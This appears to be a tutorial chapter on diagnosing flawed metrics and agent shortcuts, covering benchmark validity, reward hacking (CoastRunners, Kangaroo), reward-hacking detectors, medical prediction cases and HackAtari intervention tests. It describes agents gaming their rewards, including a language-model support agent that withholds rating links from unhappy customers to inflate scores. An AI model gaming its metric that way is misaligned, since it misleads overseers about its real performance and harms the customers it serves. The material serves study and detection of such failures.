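A metric can reward the wrong thing even when its scoring code works as designed. For example, a support agent might earn a point whenever a customer doesn't write back within 48 hours of the agent closing a request. It could do well by closing difficult requests on Friday afternoon, when many customers won't reply until Monday. An explanation that gives the day of the week as the main reason for closing a request may then accurately describe the agent's decision, even though it looks absurd.

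### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that cannot be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model benchmarks. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. For each one, they examined the ability it was meant to measure, the task, the metric, and the claims based on its results. For GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

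Most of the benchmarks in the review (78.2%) defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, but that figure is generous because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are approximate because agreement averaged only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, when a second reviewer repeated the work for 46 of the papers. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released on their own.

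A metric has face validity if it looks right, but this is as weak as evidence from a plausible explanation. Predictive validity, which is how well the metric forecasts performance in use, is more informative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

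Bean and colleagues also recommend checking whether a model's failures coincide with something the benchmark was not meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which uses brackets and quotation marks to organise data. If a model mostly fails when the format is complicated, the benchmark partly tests formatting, and an attribution that gives heavy weight to brackets might be correct. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately and letting the model retry, to see how much of the score depends on it.

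### Comparing the metric with the outcome

The main test is to measure the intended outcome independently in the same episodes, then check whether disagreements between that measurement and the metric are correlated with the suspect cue. Suppose the company with the support agent phones the customers from 400 closed requests and asks whether the agent solved their problem. The people making the calls don't know which requests earned a point.

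| When the agent closed the request | Requests | Earned a point | Solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | 100 | 92 (92%) | 61 (61%) | 31 points |
| Any other time | 300 | 240 (80%) | 234 (78%) | 2 points |

Over all 400 requests, the metric is 83% and the outcome is 74%. That gap of 9 percentage points shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Splitting the requests by the cue shows that the gap is 29 points larger on Friday afternoons than at other times. If the gap had been about 9 points in both groups, the metric would still have been flawed, but the flaw would not have explained why the agent uses the day of the week.

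To calculate the uncertainty, let d be 1 for a request that earned a point without being solved, −1 for one that was solved without earning a point, and 0 for the rest. The gap in each group is the average of d, and its standard error is √(variance of d / number of requests). If the Friday gap comes from 33 undeserved points and 2 missing ones, its standard error is 0.050. If the other group's gap comes from 15 undeserved points and 9 missing ones, its standard error is 0.016. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps is √(0.050² + 0.016²) = 0.053, so the 95% interval for the difference is about 29 ± 10 percentage points.

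The Friday requests might be harder, and hard requests might produce more undeserved points on any day. The company can test this by randomly choosing half of the requests the agent wants to close on Friday and holding them until Tuesday. If the gap shrinks for the delayed requests, the timing was responsible.

A metric may also leave out the episodes that matter most. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a language model as a customer-service agent that is told to send each customer a link for rating its performance. Another model plays either a friendly or a belligerent customer. The researchers subtract the share of friendly customers who don't get the link from the share of belligerent customers who don't, and count negative results as zero. The subtraction allows for an agent that sometimes forgets the link regardless of the customer's mood.

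If 70 customers would give five stars and 30 would give one, the true average is 3.8. An agent that sends the rating link to all the happy customers but only 6 of the unhappy ones gets an average of 4.7. Every recorded rating is genuine, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem. Someone has to contact the customers who never gave a rating. An explanation showing that the agent uses the customer's tone to decide whether to send the link would be a good reason to do so.

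Some outcomes take months to observe, or are known for only some of the cases. For slow outcomes, the main check in the toolkit *proxymate* (2026) is whether the metric and the outcome had a stable relationship in past experiments. For partly known outcomes, it is whether the known cases are representative, because the review process that produced them often introduces a bias. If the company phoned only customers who had complained, for example, it would overestimate the metric gap.

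People may also disagree about what the intended outcome is. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, asked five experts to define it for 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. The experts made separate proposals, then rated them in three rounds until at least 80% agreed. They chose game completion for Atari and energy efficiency for the robots. The second choice is debatable, since some users may want a robot that runs fast even if it wastes energy. The method makes such choices explicit but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

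Three experts then labelled 2,156 episodes, and Shihab and colleagues used these to test six automatic detectors of reward hacking. One detector learned the usual ratio between the reward and the true objective from normal episodes and flagged episodes that departed from it. Another looked for a drop in the correlation between the reward and the objective. The other four looked for signs such as sudden jumps in reward or unusual sequences of actions. The experts agreed with 78.4% of the flags, and the detectors found 81.7% of the episodes that the experts had labelled as hacking.

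These figures may not apply to an agent that rarely hacks its reward. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test episodes involve hacking. The detectors would find about 163 of them and raise 45 false alarms, which is 5.6% of the 800 normal episodes. If only 20 of 1,000 episodes in deployment involve hacking, the detectors would, at the same rates, find about 16 and raise 55 false alarms, so more than three quarters of the flags would be wrong. The flags would still be useful for choosing which episodes to review by hand.

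### Separating form from substance

When a person or a language model grades an agent's answers, the agent can raise its score by making them longer, adding headings or sounding more confident, without improving what they say. An evaluator stress test measures how much the grader responds to such changes:

1. Take a sample of answers that the grader has already scored.
2. Write a version of each answer that has the same substance in a different form, such as a longer one.
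3. Write another version that keeps the form but damages the substance, for example by reversing a recommendation or changing the dose of a drug.
4. Have people who can't see the scores check that each edit changed only what it was supposed to change.
5. Have the same grader score all the versions, several times if its scores vary.

Scores should hardly change after the edits in step 2 and should fall after those in step 3. *RubricRobustness* applies a similar test to language models that grade answers against long lists of criteria written by experts. It damages answers by reversing statements, removing parts, or adding irrelevant text. Adding irrelevant text is a useful test because it makes an answer worse without removing anything the criteria ask for, so a grader that only ticks off criteria would not lower the score.

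A stress test shows that someone could fool the grader, but not that the agent got its high score that way. To find out, one can apply the same idea to the agent's improvement during training. Suppose its answers scored 60 on average before training and 75 afterwards. An editor rewrites each set of answers in the style and length of the other.

| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Old substance | 60 | 71 |
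| New substance | 63 | 75 |

Changing the form adds 11 points with the old substance and 12 with the new, an average of 11.5. Changing the substance adds 3 points with the old form and 4 with the new, an average of 3.5. These averages are Shapley values, so they add up to the full gain of 15 points, about three quarters of which came from form. If the agent's explanations put most of the weight on headings and length, they would probably reflect what training rewarded.

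The result depends on the edits. If a language model writes them, it may share the grader's preferences. People also have to decide what counts as substance, since a clear layout, for example, can be a real improvement in a set of instructions. The test covers only the kinds of edit somebody thought of, so a grader that passes may still reward another irrelevant feature. One way to choose the edits is to start with whatever looked irrelevant in the agent's explanations.

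### How optimisation exposes a flaw

A metric can follow the intended outcome closely for ordinary behaviour and stop doing so once an agent has trained on it for long enough. *Faulty reward functions* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim was to finish the race quickly, but the agent was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. An attribution map that highlighted the three targets and ignored the course ahead would have been an accurate explanation of the agent's behaviour.

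Google DeepMind (2020) uses the same boat to explain reward shaping, which means giving an agent some of its reward on the way to a goal to make learning easier. This can change which strategy is best, unless the extra rewards are potential-based. To make them so, the designer gives every situation s a potential Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, a move from s to s′ then earns

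Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A boat that circles back to its starting point makes no net progress, but the boat in the game gained points each time it hit the targets and lost none when it returned.

A simple calculation shows why a flaw like this may appear only after a lot of training. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 possible strategies are honest. They score anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and the score is equal to the value of the outcome. The remaining strategy is an exploit that scores 120 and achieves nothing. Training tries n strategies at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The probability of never meeting the exploit is p = 0.999ⁿ, and the highest of n honest scores averages 100n/(n + 1), so

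average outcome = p · 100n/(n + 1)

average metric = average outcome + (1 − p) · 120

| Strategies tried | Average metric | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 91 | 90 |
| 100 | 101 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 113 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 120 | 0 |

The metric rises throughout, while the outcome levels off and then collapses. Testing the metric on a few randomly chosen strategies would almost certainly have shown a perfect match with the outcome. Real training doesn't choose strategies at random, so it may find an exploit much sooner than this, or never.

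*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of language models, which it presents as a hypothesis. A reward reduces many qualities to a single number, so a valid proof and an invented one may get the same score. Training then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable. This hypothesis fits the controlled experiments by Shihab and colleagues, in which the frequency of reward hacking depended on how closely the reward matched the true objective and how often the agent received it. The effect was large (1.24 standard deviations).

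One can check a particular agent for this by saving copies of it during training and measuring both the metric and the outcome for each copy on the same tasks.

| Metric from one copy to the next | Outcome | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The metric still works for this agent |
| Rises | Stays level or falls | The agent is exploiting a flaw in the metric |
| Falls | Falls | Training has damaged the agent |
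| Stays level | Rises | The metric misses a real improvement |

If a language model judges the outcome, it makes sense to use a second judge. The agent may have learned to produce whatever the first judge scores highly, in which case the two judges' scores will start to diverge.

The saved copies can also help explain an odd attribution. If the suspect cue becomes important around the time the metric and the outcome diverge, the agent probably uses it to exploit the flaw. If the cue was important much earlier, while both were rising, it may be unrelated to the flaw.

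If there are no saved copies of the agent, an evaluator can have it produce several answers to each request, keep the highest-scoring one, and measure the outcome for that answer. Repeating this with 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers gives a rough version of the same curve. It shows how well the metric tracks the outcome as selection gets stronger, but it can miss exploits that the agent would learn only through further training.

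### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one data set, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. But another system, which learned readable rules from the data, had learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

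Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment was very effective. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing problems earlier and get help sooner.

Some invented figures show how this can happen.

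| | Share in intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 4% | 30% | 6.6% |
| No asthma | 20% | 7% | 12% | 11% |

The overall death rate for patients with asthma is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%. A model that learns only from the last column will correctly predict that patients with asthma die less often. If a hospital used this prediction to send them home, their risk of death would be 30%.

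The metric compared the model's predictions with deaths under the treatment that patients received. To decide who can safely go home, a hospital needs to know what would happen without that treatment. A model could predict the recorded deaths perfectly and still be dangerous for this purpose. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients would have received the same kind of care. Caruana points out that a model that uses asthma would be more accurate for an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care. The fault therefore lies in using recorded deaths to measure the need for hospital care.

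Nobody can measure the intended outcome in the same episodes here, because a patient in intensive care can't also be at home. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to collect better data would usually be unethical. Their explanation therefore rests mainly on the judgement of doctors, who thought it was "probably" right. Hospital records could show whether patients with asthma did get more intensive care. Comparing treated with untreated patients would be less reliable, since doctors tend to treat the sickest patients most intensively.

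The project decided against using the neural network because, although the asthma rule could be fixed, nobody could tell what similar patterns the network had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more transparent model on 14,199 patients from the study. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so people can see exactly what each one contributes. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The transparent model had also learned the asthma pattern, and it predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, and called for further investigation.

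With this model, an expert can set asthma's contribution to zero or make it positive. This repair would probably lower the model's score slightly on the flawed test metric, because the recorded deaths do follow the pattern. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data does not solve the problem. This is probably because a model can partly reconstruct it from related features, such as wheezing.

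Some features of the risk curves suggest that a model's predictions reflect treatment as well as illness. Risk was lower for patients without a recorded result for one blood test, probably because doctors didn't order it for people who looked healthy. Risk also jumped at the ages of 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, although the second jump could be an artefact of the model. Kellis and co-authors looked for such patterns in four data sets and found sudden changes in risk near round-number thresholds for treatment. They also found risk factors that appeared protective because patients who had them were treated more aggressively. A jump at a round number is a useful clue that treatment is affecting the curve, because illness usually gets worse gradually while treatment rules have sharp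 cut-offs.

### Sepsis alerts that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chances of survival. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a record system used by many US hospitals, scores each patient's risk every 20 minutes using information such as antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order predicts a diagnosis of sepsis. But an explanation that lists antibiotics as a reason for high risk looks backwards, because antibiotics treat infections.

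If a model predicts sepsis from a doctor's order for antibiotics, the prediction comes too late to warn that doctor. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this affected one model's performance. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis.

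| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance, since about 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same share as among all patients. The middle row, which is closer to how such models are usually tested, doesn't show this because in 84.8% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

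Kamran and colleagues also tested each type of order separately. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when they counted only predictions made before a blood culture, but just to 0.61 when they counted only those made before fluids. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so we would expect the larger drop there if the model depended on their suspicions. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, told the University of Michigan's news site (2024) that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

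However, earlier predictions are also harder. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cut-offs, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. As a rough estimate, more than half of the Epic model's drop might have happened even without orders to rely on. The other 0.06 is consistent with dependence on doctors' behaviour, but the two models also differ in other ways.

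Scoring each stay by its highest prediction may also help explain an AUROC below 0.5. The highest of many predictions tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so an early cut-off tends to lower the scores of patients with sepsis relative to the others if the others are scored over longer periods. This would affect both models, which is another reason to look at the difference between them. The study covered one medical centre, and an order is only an approximate sign of what a doctor suspected.

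The model's training target had a similar flaw. According to Tech Brew (2021), Epic trained it to predict when doctors would bill for treating sepsis. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute also says that Epic based its definition of sepsis on treatment and care. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote this study and an earlier one, said that the model was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing". Epic objected that the earlier study had left out the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model.

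The model had correctly learned that patients who get blood cultures and antibiotics often have sepsis. A hospital could use that to forecast how many beds sepsis patients will need. For an early warning, however, the metric should count only predictions made before doctors act. Kamran and colleagues apply this cut-off in their last row, and a developer could apply it to the training data too.

A definition based on symptoms and test results avoids the link to billing, but it may still set the target time too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many models use as their training target. A model that predicted Sepsis-3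 five hours in advance would count as early on its benchmark, but its alert would come, on average, two hours after these clinicians wanted to start treatment.

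## Changing the environment to find out what the agent relies on

If the metric holds up, the next check is to change the suspected cue in the environment, keep the task the same, and see whether the agent still performs well. Blurring or covering part of an image can produce pictures the environment would never show, whereas if a tester moves an enemy in a game, the game draws a normal picture of the new situation. Most of the evidence on this method comes from Atari games, where researchers can alter one object and rerun the same trained agent as often as they like.

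### Turning an impression into a claim

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims gave a reason for what the agent did, but only three had further experimental evidence. In one of those three, the maps suggested that an agent playing the maze game Ms. Pac-Man had memorised positions. To test this, the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and carried on with its usual actions.

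Some claims were too vague to test. One said that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could refute that. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

X is salient, so the agent has learned R, which produces behaviour B.

A claim about what an agent relies on can take the form "X is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise R, which makes it do B". X is a set of things on the screen that people can name, R is what the agent has learned to recognise, and B is a pattern of actions over many frames. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks. Agents often dig a narrow tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps highlight it. The claim is then "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise an unfinished tunnel, which makes it hit the ball towards the tunnel". If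 this is true, moving the tunnel should move both the highlight and the agent's aim.

### Three classes of intervention

Atrey and colleagues divide interventions on images into three classes, according to what changes besides the pixels.

| Class | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
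| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes too, unintentionally | Teleporting the player's character to a new position |

Most attribution methods that alter the input distort it. In a semantics-preserving intervention, the game renders the changed image, and a tunnel moved to the left remains a tunnel.

A fat-hand intervention changes the factor being tested and something else that could affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent avoids nearby enemies, and moves the agent's character next to one. The character now also has different escape routes and a different part of the board left to cover, so a change in behaviour could have several causes. Moving the enemy instead is better, though the enemy may still block a path.

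Whether a change preserves a concept depends on how the claim states that concept. For example, shifting the bricks sideways preserves "tunnel" but not "tunnel on the right-hand side". Testers therefore need to write the claim down before choosing the change.

### A tunnel, a score and some enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of each object. They used agents trained with one standard method and computed three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, on blurring small regions and on masking whole objects.

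In Breakout, the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's salience therefore depended heavily on its location, which is evidence against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels in general. The agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them. The researchers measured salience but not where the agent sent the ball, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the saliency map than about the agent's strategy.

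The second case was Amidar, in which a character has to walk along every passage while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the character. The researchers suspected that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route, since the game always runs in the same way. They altered the number on the screen in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
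- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

Altering the displayed score worsened the agent's performance by different amounts, usually because the agent died earlier. The displayed number has no effect on the game, so the maps correctly identified it as something the agent depended on. But the score stayed about as salient under every alteration, however much performance fell. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. A map can therefore correctly identify a cue without showing how the agent uses it. Random numbers and resets, which disrupt the order of the scores, clearly hurt performance. This is consistent with the agent having memorised a route but does not prove it.

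The third claim, that the agent recognises enemies close to it, was based on the researchers' impression that nearby enemies looked more salient. In recorded play, the blurring method gave nearer enemies somewhat more importance, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was statistically significant. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect under the other two methods. Something else that varied with distance, such as the part of the board, may have produced the pattern in recorded play. The agent might still avoid nearby enemies. To find out, a tester would have to put enemies in its path and count collisions.

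### The Pong agents that followed their opponent

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. Agents trained by trial and error can win easily, and saliency maps of their decisions highlight the ball and both paddles, as most people would expect.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a problem that these maps had concealed. They built concept-bottleneck agents, which must base every decision on quantities that people can read. The agent receives a list of objects and their properties, such as their positions, and calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers convert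 it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.

In one example, the tree for Pong chose its action by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between that paddle's height and the ball's was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be easier to track.

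The tree showed only how the concept-bottleneck agent worked. To find out whether ordinary deep networks had learned the same thing, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle while it kept playing as usual. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play.

Hiding an object that has always been on the screen is a drastic change. A milder one is to freeze the opponent after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. The opponent remains visible and the game should be no harder, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is going. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores for PPO, a widely used training algorithm. The table also includes a random player's score in the original game, taken from the concept-bottleneck paper.

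| Player | Original Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent trained on the original | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO agent trained with the freezing opponent | | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random player | −20.7 | −20.1 |

The agent went from winning comfortably to losing heavily. It still did better than random play, so it probably made some use of the ball. There is no sign in the human players' scores that freezing the opponent made the game harder, though these people played poorly and the averages may cover as few as three of them. The agent trained with the freezing opponent won easily, so the changed game is easy for an agent that has learned it.

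The map was plausible, and it may have been faithful in a limited sense, since all three objects may have affected the output. But a reader would have concluded that the agent was tracking the ball. People who investigate only odd-looking explanations would have missed this agent, so it makes sense to run the same tests on some agents whose maps look sensible.

To repair the concept-bottleneck agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects, made some other simplifications, and retrained it. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in the original game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against a hidden opponent. An agent can therefore play Pong well without seeing its opponent. Whether following the opponent's paddle counts as a shortcut depends on the conditions in which the agent will be used, because the cue always works against the standard opponent.

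The reliance also varies between agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the freezing test with several training methods. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, but the score of IMPALA, a method designed to train on many machines at once, only fell from 9 to 6. Two PPO agents that saw simplified images of the objects instead of the raw screen both dropped to 12, from 18 and 19. Finding a shortcut in one agent is a good reason to test other agents for it, since they may not share it.

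Concept-bottleneck agents also have drawbacks. Somebody has to decide which objects and relations to include, and the researchers mostly read the objects from the game's memory instead of detecting them in the image. But such an agent can help diagnose the original without replacing it. One can train it on the same task, read its decision tree, and test whether the original uses the same cue.

### Why researchers make the games easier

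An agent that does badly in a harder version of a game may have relied on a shortcut, or the new version may be too difficult for it. Blüml and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using changes that should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. An agent that has learned the task as people understand it should then do at least as well as before.

In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road full of moving cars. When the researchers stopped all the cars, people's average score rose from 18 to 36, but a PPO agent's fell from 31 to 8. Their toolkit, HackAtari, makes such changes by overwriting values in the game's memory, and now offers 224 variations of 33 games.

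To check that the changes did not make the games harder, the researchers recruited people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained, eight or nine per game, after the researchers excluded people who, for example, had stopped playing or had technical problems.

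People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation had a different maze. Everyone played the original first, so practice may have raised the later scores and tiredness may have lowered them. Practice probably does not explain the largest gains, such as the rise from 1,373 to 7,540 in Frostbite, where the researchers stopped the ice blocks from moving. The researchers tested the agents without further training, so the agents could not practise.

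IMPALA adapted best among the standard deep agents, but its performance still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. Concept-bottleneck agents lost less than 30% of their performance in nine of the games, although they also failed at many changes to the rules.

Some of IMPALA's ten large drops are weak evidence of shortcuts. By the paper's published scores, the ten include Ms. Pac-Man, which people also found harder. In three others (Kangaroo, Seaquest and River Raid), the variation removed enemies or restricted shooting, which took away a source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch. Without monkeys, IMPALA's score fell from 6,244 to 0. That drop exposes the flaw in the metric but doesn't show that the agent relied on a misleading cue. In *HackAtari*, even a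 PPO agent trained on the version without monkeys scored 0, probably because it never reached the joey by chance and had no reward to learn from.

In the other six games, the drop is harder to explain unless the agent depends on details that people don't need. Even there, a lower score doesn't show which details those are.

### Could any unfamiliar input upset the network?

Any change might confuse these agents, whether or not it affects a cue they rely on, because they have only ever seen one version of each game. For example, when Blüml and colleagues coloured the player's character red in Boxing, IMPALA's score fell from 94 to −3, and the scores of all the other deep agents they tested also fell to around zero or below. The agents may have failed to recognise their own character.

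One answer is to make a second change of similar size to something that should not matter. The Breakout results contain such a comparison.

| Agent | Original | All bricks recoloured | Paddle and ball recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 |

Recolouring the bricks did not harm the PPO agent, even though they cover far more of the screen than the paddle and ball. Its collapse in the last column is not a reaction to just any new colour. Recolouring the bricks alone cut the score of i-DQN, a recent version of an older training method, by 60%, so part of its collapse may be a reaction to unfamiliar colours. Testers need to run this control on the agent they are diagnosing, since the result for another agent may differ.

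It can also help to vary the size of the change. In Space Invaders, the researchers moved the player's protective shields sideways by one pixel and then by three. The PPO agent scored 1,406 in the original game, 1,533 after the first change and 1,158 after the second. DQN, the older method that i-DQN builds on, dropped from 4,173 to 1,314 and then to 475. People would hardly notice a one-pixel shift, and it barely affects how the game works. Because DQN lost most of its score after such a shift, a similar loss after some other small change would be weak evidence about which cue it uses.

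Training another agent on the changed game can show whether the new version contains enough information to win, as the PPO agent that scored 18.1 against the freezing opponent did, but it does not show why the first agent lost. For that, it is more useful to train an agent with a cue that varies during training, or one that never has access to the cue. The concept-bottleneck agent without the opponent never had access to it, and that agent coped with the hidden paddle.

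Putting two cues in conflict and watching which one the agent follows gives the most specific evidence. If a Pong agent follows the opponent, and the opponent's paddle is frozen, the agent should line its own paddle up with the frozen one even when the ball goes elsewhere. A confused agent would have no reason to make that particular mistake, so recording the paddle's position would distinguish the two better than recording the score.

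Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, used a conflict of this kind. They trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong: one with a single ball, one with a second ball that earned nothing, and one with a second ball that earned points. They then sent two balls towards each agent that arrived at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. They repeated this with 100 different pairs of paths and recorded which ball each agent hit.

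The agents' choices matched the attributions, averaged over 150 frames for each object. Agents more often hit the ball with the higher attribution. When agents were trained with a worthless second ball, that ball still received some attribution, and the agents sometimes hit it. This supports attribution maps, at least when researchers average them over many frames and compare objects that look alike. It does not contradict the Pong case, because Beylier and colleagues tested a choice between two balls, not between the ball and the opponent's paddle.

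### Designing a test

A test of this kind has six steps:

1. Write the claim in the form given above, and say what the agent should do after the change if the claim is true and if it is false.
2. Change the suspected cue so that it no longer agrees with the information the agent should be using. Freezing the opponent is better than hiding it, because every object stays on the screen.
3. Choose a control change that is similar in size, brightness and position but affects something irrelevant.
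4. Check that the change has taken effect and that the agent can still earn points in the same way.
5. Run the agent and a random player in the original, the changed version and the control.
6. Compare the scores, and record the specific behaviour that the claim predicts.

The fourth step matters because a change can fail without the tester noticing. Pong stores the opponent's position in two memory cells, and the game immediately overwrites one of them, so editing that cell has no effect. *JAXtari* (2026) makes such edits easier by rebuilding the games' logic from scratch, so testers can alter the rules and objects directly.

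The number of episodes depends on how much scores vary and how small a difference matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between episodes and δ the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

episodes. If Pong scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, a difference of 5 points requires 16 × 36/25 = 23 episodes per version, and a difference of 2 points requires 144. Blüml and colleagues used 30 episodes per version, which is enough for a collapse like the one in Pong. It is too few for smaller effects in games with erratic scores. IMPALA's score in Space Invaders fell from 11,514 to 8,252 when the shields moved by three pixels, but the 95% intervals were 5,439 to 19,878 and 4,306 to 13,849, so this may be chance.

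Running more episodes with one agent makes the result more precise only for that agent. This is enough to diagnose an agent already in use, but supporting a claim about a training method requires testing several separately trained agents.

Raw scores can mislead because some versions are easier to score in by accident. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a random player. If M is the agent's average score and R the random player's, the relative change is

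[(M_changed − R_changed) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

For the PPO agent in the Pong table, M − R is 16.0 + 20.7 = 36.7 in the original and −12.6 + 20.1 = 7.5 with the freezing opponent. The change is (7.5 − 36.7)/36.7 = −80%. A change of −100% means that the agent scores the same as a random player. In one version of Bowling, IMPALA did worse than chance even though its raw score rose from 45 to 62, because a random player scores 90 in that version. Bowling is therefore one of the ten games with a large drop.

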